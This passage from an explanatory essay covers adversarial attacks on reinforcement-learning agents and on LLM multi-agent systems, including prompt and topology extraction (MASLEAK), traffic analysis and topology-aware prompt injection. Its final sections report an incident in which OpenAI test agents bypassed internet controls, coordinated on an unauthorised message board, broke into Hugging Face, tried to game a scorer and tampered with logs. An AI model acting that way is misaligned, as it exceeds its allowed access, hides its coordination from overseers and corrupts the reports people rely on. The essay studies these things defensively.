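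The new blocker never learned to block. It drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without any contact. To find out whether the runner was losing because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues gave it a mask. They replaced the numbers that describe the blocker's position with constants typical of the start of a game, so the runner always saw a blocker standing in its usual place. They then tested the masked runner against the same blockers as before. These are the shares of games that the blocker won:

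| Runner | Ordinary blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The mask made the attack almost useless, but the runner lost 31 more games in every 100 against the ordinary blocker. Against a mixture of the two blockers, the mask reduces the runner's total losses only if more than about 27% of its opponents are adversarial. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in their other games, which include a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling.

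### Why blindness helped

An agent can ignore information that doesn't help it, but the runner had never learned to ignore a blocker lying on the ground. It had trained against opponents that stood up and blocked, and the reactions it learned from them made it vulnerable to a blocker that behaved differently.

The mask shows that the attack worked through the runner's observations. If the blocker's body had been a real obstacle, the masked runner would have tripped over it too. An unfamiliar sight alone wasn't enough to cause a fall, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The attacker had to find positions that this runner handled badly. (In the penalty shootout, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some of those victims couldn't cope with anything unusual.)

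A mask can't be expected to stop attacks that work through physical contact. Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner against the adversarial blocker, which reduced that blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new blocker against the improved runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

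*Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 of these numbers in sumo between humanoids and 15 in sumo between four-legged robots, and the attack was much more successful against humanoids. But four-legged robots are probably also harder to knock off balance, which may explain part of the difference. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar weakness in a robot with few inputs and a full view of the state. The robot had to move two boxes to a cart, and in a typical failure it froze because a simulated human was loitering around a corner.

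Gleave and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the masked runner, so the 1% in the table is the win rate of an attacker trained against the unmasked runner. An attacker who knew about the mask could use the ordinary blocker's policy instead and win 78% of games. The mask therefore lowers the highest attacker win rate in the table by only 8 percentage points, from 86% to 78%. A blocker trained against the masked runner might remove even that advantage.

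### Hiding the victim's policy from the attacker

In the SUB-PLAY tests, hiding the predators from the prey hardly reduced the attack's success. Ma and colleagues also tested three defences that change the predators' policy.

Ma and colleagues first retrained the predators against the attack. The attack still worked after five rounds, and they point out that retraining may only move a weakness elsewhere. As a second defence, they kept adjusting the predators' policy after deployment. This helped only a little, probably because the adjusted policy stayed close to the one the attacker had practised against.

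In the third defence, the predators have a pool of policies and choose from it. The attacker practises either against every policy in the pool or against only a third of them. The table gives the change in the attack's effectiveness, where −100% would mean that it had failed completely:

| Limit on the prey's view | Practised against all | Practised against a third | Average for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
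| Uncertainty | −0.25% to +0.10% | −25.8% to +9.7% | −6.9% |
| Distance | −0.29% to +0.14% | −43.4% to +0.3% | −17.8% |
| Region | −0.24% to 0 | −37.4% to −8.0% | −21.1% |

The pool made no difference to an attacker that could practise against all of it. If the attacker could practise against only a third of it, the attack lost 13% of its effectiveness on average over 30 settings. The attack became more effective in four of them, with the largest improvement for three prey that couldn't see the predators at all. Ma and colleagues don't explain the improvements, which may be due to chance or to the attacker having practised against predators that were harder to beat than the rest.

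The changes in the first column are suspiciously small. A catch rate near 60%, measured over 1,000 games, has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone should usually produce changes of more than 0.3%. The column may contain fractions instead of percentages, and the changes would then range from −29% to +14%. But Ma and colleagues interpret an entry of −0.07 as a decrease of 0.07%.

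The results for a third of the pool suggest that the policies share many weaknesses. Ma and colleagues trained three teams of predators for each setting, so the attacker probably practised against one policy out of three. If the predators used all three equally often in the test, an attack that worked only against the familiar policy would have lost about 67% of its effect. The average loss was 13%, which means the attack kept about 80% of its effect against unfamiliar policies. The three teams differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Ma and colleagues recommend making the pool more diverse and replacing its policies from time to time.

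### Attacks through a bystander

An attacker may not even need to take part in the victims' game. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker controls neutral agents, such as other cars on a road, that have no role in the victims' task. During a game, it has only its own agents' partial observations. It has no access to the victims' policies, observations or rewards, but after each game it learns the result and the condition of every victim. The victims' policies are fixed. These are their win rates in four StarCraft battles and two driving tasks:

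| Victims' task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The paper's claim that the attack always reduced the win rate to 10% or less is true only of the battles. Comparing the attack with neutral agents that move at random would help to show how much of the damage came from learned behaviour and how much from extra traffic.

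The researchers also compared two ways for the attacker to judge its progress during training. One calculated a reward at each step from the full state, and the other estimated it from the attacker's partial view and the final result. The estimate worked better in the battle between eight marines and on the highway, and about equally well in two harder battles, so hiding the full state gave the victims no clear protection. But the two methods also calculate rewards differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding information.

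Retraining the victims to defend against the bystanders raised their win rate under attack in one battle from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% when nobody attacked. Retraining therefore improves the overall win rate only if attacks occur in more than about 43% of games. An existing defence called PATROL did much better in the battle between two marines, winning 82% of games under attack and 98% without one. But when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate under attack dropped to 38%.

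### Attacks on what a team observes

Other attackers make small changes to what the victims observe, for instance by interfering with their sensors. Earlier attacks on deployed teams usually chose harmful changes using a copy of the victims' policy. An attacker without access to the policy could imitate it, but only with records of what the victims observed and how they responded.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests two attackers that don't know the victims' rewards or policies. The first can read and alter the victims' observations but can't see their actions. The second can alter the observations but can't read them. Both know how many agents there are and what form their observations take. Both try to make teammates' views of the world inconsistent. In a battle, for example, each soldier might think a different enemy is the weakest,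 so they fail to attack the same one.

The researchers tested these two attackers on 22 cooperative tasks. In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of them did as well as or better than an attacker that had imitated the victims' policy. In five of six StarCraft battles, the first attacker beat the imitator at many attack strengths. It needed only 1,000 time steps of observations to prepare. The second attacker did well in many foraging and warehouse tasks, but in three of the battles it was hardly better than random noise.

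In some tasks, the first attacker mainly slowed the victims down. The table shows how much longer the foraging teams took under the strongest attack, in the versions where agents didn't all have to act together to collect food:

| What each agent can see | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | +286% | +111% |
| Two squares in each direction | +72% | +54% |
| One square in each direction | +12% | +23% |

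Teams that saw less suffered smaller delays, but this may not be because their narrow view protected them. They probably took longer even without the attack, which left less room for delay if the games had a time limit. In the 8 × 8 game with a two-square view, the delay was the same at the two highest attack strengths, which suggests that games were reaching such a limit. A narrow view did make this attack harder to prepare, because the attacker has to learn how teammates' observations are normally related, and those observations have less in common when each agent sees only its own surroundings.

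### What "black-box" leaves out

All the attacks below count as black-box attacks because the attacker can't read the victims' policy. They still differ greatly in what the attacker can see and change:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| SUB-PLAY | Some or none of the victims | Its own agents' actions |
| Neutral bystanders | Its own agents' partial view and the final result | Its own agents' actions |
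| Altering observations after reading them | The victims' observations | The victims' observations |
| Altering observations without reading them | Nothing | The victims' observations |
| *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* | Its own and the victim's observations | Its own agent's actions |
| *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* | The full state and the victims' observations and actions | One victim's observations at a time |

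The last attacker can also take control of the victims' actions during training. Keeping the full state secret might stop this attack, but not attacks that never use the full state. An attacker that can alter every sensor reading but sees nothing isn't necessarily weaker than one that sees everything but can only move its own robot. These attackers worked in different games against different victims, so comparing their success rates wouldn't show how much seeing more helps an attacker.

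### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system except the key. Security engineers apply the same principle to other systems, which should be safe even if an attacker knows how they work. The principle allows a defender to keep a design secret, but not to depend on that secrecy.

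A design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace. Every copy of a robot may contain the same policy, so an attacker that buys one can practise against it and then attack all the others. A key is easier to replace, and the defender can calculate how much protection it gives. A thief who knows everything about a lock except its four-digit code still has 10,000 codes to try.

Patrols depend on the attacker not knowing where the guards are, but this is consistent with the principle because the guards' position each night acts as a key. The defender of the two gates can safely announce that it tosses a fair coin each night to place its guards, as long as it hides where they are that night.

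The masked runner can use the same idea. A runner that always wears the mask depends on a secret design, because an attacker that finds out can switch to ordinary blocking and win 78% of games. Suppose the runner instead decides at random before each game, and wears the mask 34% of the time. By the win rates in the first table, the ordinary blocker and the adversarial blocker would then each win about 57% of games, even if the attacker knew these odds. (A third blocker, trained against this mixture, might do better.)

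The runner has to choose at random before every game whether to wear the mask. If it chose once and kept the result, the attacker could test it with the adversarial blocker, which wins 86% of games against a runner that can see and 1% against a masked one. After a single win, the attacker could be more than 99% sure that the runner wasn't masked.

Secretly choosing a policy at random protects the defender only if the attacker's best response depends on which policy is chosen. The predators' pool of policies gave little or no protection against an attacker that had trained against every policy in it, apparently because much the same escape worked against them all. In the two-gate game, this would be like choosing at random between two guards who both always stand at the north gate.

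Preparing for an attacker that knows everything can also hurt the defender, as it did in An and colleagues' security games, but a defender that assumes an attacker knows less than it does can lose more than it hoped to gain.

Keeping a design secret may still give the defender time. How much time depends on how quickly the attacker can learn the design and how quickly the defender can replace it. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the attacker had the advantage because it could train the prey far faster than the defender could train a new team of predators.

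## What do attackers and defenders see in systems of language-model agents?

An attacker can often work out much of the design of a system of language-model agents from its answers, sometimes by asking fewer than ten questions. The company running the agents can see less than it needs to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to find out.

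### How such systems are built

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A developer turns one into an agent by giving it a system prompt, which is a standing text that sets its role, along with instructions for its task and tools such as web search. The developer links several agents into a team. In a system that gives financial advice, for example, one agent might collect market data, a second might assess the risks and a third might write the advice. The pattern of who sends work to whom is called the topology. It can be a chain, as in this example, or a star, a tree or a denser network.

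*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes what each party normally sees. A user sends a request to the first agent and gets an answer from the last one. Each agent sees only the output of the agents directly before it, and can't read the others' instructions. Developers keep the rest secret because others could easily copy a good design that took a lot of work to find.

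The design of a system of language-model agents is hidden, unlike the rules of poker, and even a small team has many possible designs. Suppose five agents always work in the same order and each agent's work must reach the last one, directly or through other agents. The first agent can pass its output to one or more of the four after it, which gives 15 options. The second has 7 options, the third 3 and the fourth 1, so there are 15 × 7 × 3 × 1 = 315 possible topologies. With seven agents there are 615,195.

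### Recovering the design from the answers

An attacker can get the agents to describe themselves instead of guessing. Wang and colleagues' attack, MASLEAK, uses only the public interface and a rough idea of what the system is for. To learn something about an agent in the middle of the team, the attacker's question has to reach that agent, the agent has to disclose the information, and the disclosure has to survive editing by all the later agents. The chance of success is the product of these three probabilities, so if each is 0.9, the attacker succeeds about 73% of the time.

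Earlier attacks on single agents worked only on the second step. In one comparison, the best of them scored 0.09 out of 1 overall, while MASLEAK scored 0.74.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 810 artificial applications for software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| What the attacker recovered | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
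|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Topology | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| System prompts, similar in meaning | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| System prompts, word for word | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Task instructions, similar in meaning | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Task instructions, word for word | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tools | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

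The paper's summary reports an average success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions, which matches the similarity scores for GPT-4o alone, but the average over all four models is 79%. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models.

The topology scores are also less impressive than they look. A score is higher when fewer changes are needed to turn the attacker's reconstruction into the true network, relative to the largest possible number of changes. On teams in which every agent is linked to every other, MASLEAK scored between 0.77 and 0.84, but an attacker that counted the agents correctly and always guessed a chain would average about 0.79. This estimate assumes that the four team sizes are equally common and that the largest possible number of changes is the number needed to delete one network and build the other from scratch.

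The attack did about as well on two commercial platforms, with overall scores of 0.79 on ten CrewAI applications and 0.81 on ten Coze applications. The researchers set up all 20 themselves, using public designs for CrewAI and PhD students' designs for Coze, so these tests didn't include other companies' secret products. The attack extracted very little from one of the 20, a screenplay-writing application, and scored 0.23 on it.

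### Defences that watch the text

Wang and colleagues tested five defences designed for single agents. Three of them warn the agents about malicious instructions, remind them of their task or separate the user's text from the agents' own instructions. These three lowered the score for word-for-word recovery of system prompts from 0.62 to between 0.46 and 0.48, and had less effect on the other scores.

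The other two look for compromised answers. One checks whether an agent still follows a simple test instruction, and it missed 82% of attacks. The other looks for unusual wording. It missed 72% and wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal answers. Wang and colleagues call such detection ineffective, but the attacker needs several answers. If the second detector's errors were independent, it would catch an attacker at least once in five answers about 80% of the time, and wrongly flag about 4% of ordinary users who asked five questions. (The errors probably aren't independent, since an attacker's questions resemble each other.)

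A filter aimed at the links between agents worked much better against MASLEAK. In *WebWeaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) blocked agents' names and requests for them, and MASLEAK's ability to recover the topology fell almost to zero. Their own attack still worked despite the filter, because it recognises agents by how they write.

### An attacker inside the team

WebWeaver's attacker controls one agent in the system, as a university might in a joint project with others. It also knows which agents take part and has recorded similar conversations in its own team of agents. It therefore sees more than MASLEAK's attacker, which only sends questions through the public interface. WebWeaver presents its attacker's access as more realistic than MASLEAK's, but it describes MASLEAK's attacker as controlling the agent that starts the system.

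In the passive version, the attacker's agent just reads the messages it receives. A classifier identifies each sender from the text, which reveals the agent's own links. Another model, trained on the topologies of other teams, fills in the rest. In the active version, the agent also gets its neighbours to pass on their conversations, and those of their neighbours. Xiong and colleagues measured both with the F1 score, which is high only if most of the reported links exist and most of the existing links are reported:

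| Test questions | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| School mathematics | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Factual statements | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Stereotypes | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The differences of 0.08 to 0.19 roughly indicate how much the extra conversations help, although the two versions also use different methods. The passive version guesses some links without direct evidence, so it should do worse against a team unlike the ones it trained on.

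### An observer outside the encryption

Someone watching the network can see when data packets pass, how large they are and which way they go, even when the messages are encrypted. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used this information to identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on. Their classifier's accuracy reached 90.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. It could still identify the task from just one agent's traffic.

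The conditions favoured the observer. Every agent used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the observer knew where each job began and ended and had labelled examples of all ten kinds of task. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't try to infer the topology.

Defenders can use the same traces to find out which agents are active on their own networks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers agents that employees run without permission, reports that one method identifies the agent behind encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. The method comes from *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which presents it as a threat to users. It needs a monitoring point on the network and a trained model for each agent, and it doesn't identify the user or program responsible. Websites can also learn about visiting agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) finds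 that some agents send combinations of technical details that an ordinary browser couldn't send, though other differences probably reflect the computer an agent runs on.

### Showing the attacker a false structure

Agents that work together tend to produce related text, and an attack called CIA uses this to infer which agents are linked. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a defence designed to mislead CIA. The agents work as usual, but MIRAGE rewrites the reasoning that an outsider might see, hiding signs of some real links and adding signs of false ones.

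He and colleagues measured how often CIA ranked a pair of linked agents above a pair with no link, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. CIA did so between 70% and 81% of the time against simple defences, and between 64% and 68% of the time against MIRAGE, which had little effect on the quality of the team's work. Since CIA still did better than guessing, it could infer some of the structure from the text even with MIRAGE in place.

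CIA was also designed before this defence existed. MIRAGE requires the false topology to differ from the real one by at least a set amount. An attacker that knew this rule could reconstruct the false topology and then rule out every topology close to it, much as an observer could work out the goal that the radar hides.

The defence also depends on the attacker seeing only the rewritten text. *Illusion* (2026), a later defence, assumes that the attacker has already obtained the real messages between agents, but still calls this attacker "black-box". In research on language-model agents, as in research on attacks on robots, that term covers very different kinds of access.

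### How much is it worth to know the structure?

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin et al., 2025) tested two existing attacks that don't account for how agents are connected. They succeeded between 37% and 77% of the time against single agents, but never caused a harmful action, such as deleting a file, in the three multi-agent systems tested. In one case, the attack misled the agent that reads web pages, but the harmful instruction never reached an agent that could act on it.

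Liang and colleagues' own attack infers the topology from outside, then plans a route through it. It succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts on the same three systems. The increase from zero overstates the value of knowing the topology, because the new attack, unlike the old ones, was also built to get through several agents. Isolating that value would require running the same attack with the true topology, an inferred one and a wrong one.

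*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also finds that attacks become substantially stronger when the attacker accounts for how the system routes messages. It compares them with attacks that weren't optimised at all, so some of the improvement may come from the optimisation itself.

Liang and colleagues conclude that hiding the topology gives weak protection, since their attacker started without knowing it. Their prototype defence, which limits how far agents trust each other, blocked 94.8% of the attack's spread in preliminary tests. Unlike a secret topology, limits on trust could still work after the attacker has learned the design.

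### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was the main one involved. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

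*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, with Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

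The dates below come from these reports, OpenAI's technical report, its first announcement (2026) and CyberScoop (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the break-in develops in OpenAI's research environment |
| 7–13 July | Agents use the message board, in the period OpenAI defined as the incident |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
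| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face therefore knew about the break-in no more than three days after the attack ended, while OpenAI took seven days to connect it to its own agents. Based on a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already revoked. Each company apparently had part of the information, since Hugging Face had found a break-in and OpenAI had found out what its agents had been doing.

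Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But a detector that works well on customers' requests may be less useful in a test of hacking skills, because agents are supposed to hack in such a test, and signs of hacking do little to distinguish a real attack from normal work.

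### What the agents were trying to find out

The early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on 29 July, was that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. METR later found that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the program that scored their answers worked.

According to a summary of the joint report by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days working out how to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs to do so. In game-theoretic terms, the agents didn't know their own payoffs and attacked other systems to learn about those payoffs.

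Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the outside investigation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges exclude May, so the account of how the behaviour developed that month comes from OpenAI itself. The investigators state that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

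### Which assumptions from small games fail?

Some results from small games don't depend on the details of the agents. A defence that works against an attacker who knows the topology also works against one who doesn't. Acting on private information still reveals it, as with the burglar who knows where the goods are. When Wang and colleagues told agents to reason step by step, MASLEAK's overall score rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78. They suggest that the extra reasoning gave the attack more chances to extract information.

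Other results need assumptions that don't hold for these systems. Ma and colleagues' attack, for example, relied on victims whose policy never changed. A language model's behavior depends on everything it has read during the task, even though its parameters can stay the same for months. An agent that finds a new trick on a message board may behave differently a minute later. In theory, the attacker or defender could add each agent's full history to the hidden state, as Oliehoek and colleagues do, but in these systems the history may be thousands of pages long.

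Security games usually assume that both sides' payoffs are known. Although OpenAI had designed the test and trained the agents, the published account of the agents' motive changed between July and August. A defender can learn an attacker's priorities from its responses, as the guard of two sites did, only if the attacker strikes repeatedly and its priorities stay the same.

Calculating a belief by Bayes' rule also requires a list of possible observations and the probability of each. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word messages, most of them nonsense. Researchers avoid this problem by training classifiers, which can recognise patterns without such a list. But a classifier like Pouryousef and colleagues' always picks one of the labels it was trained on, ten in this case, even when the team is doing something that none of them describes.

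The hunter drone knows that there is one intruder, but a defender monitoring language-model agents may not know how many of them are working together. OpenAI's test was set up for about 1,200 separate agents, yet many of them worked as a group for at least a week. A monitor that assigns zero probability to messages between isolated agents can't conclude that they are working together, however strangely they behave, just as the robot that never considers jamming can't conclude that it is being jammed.
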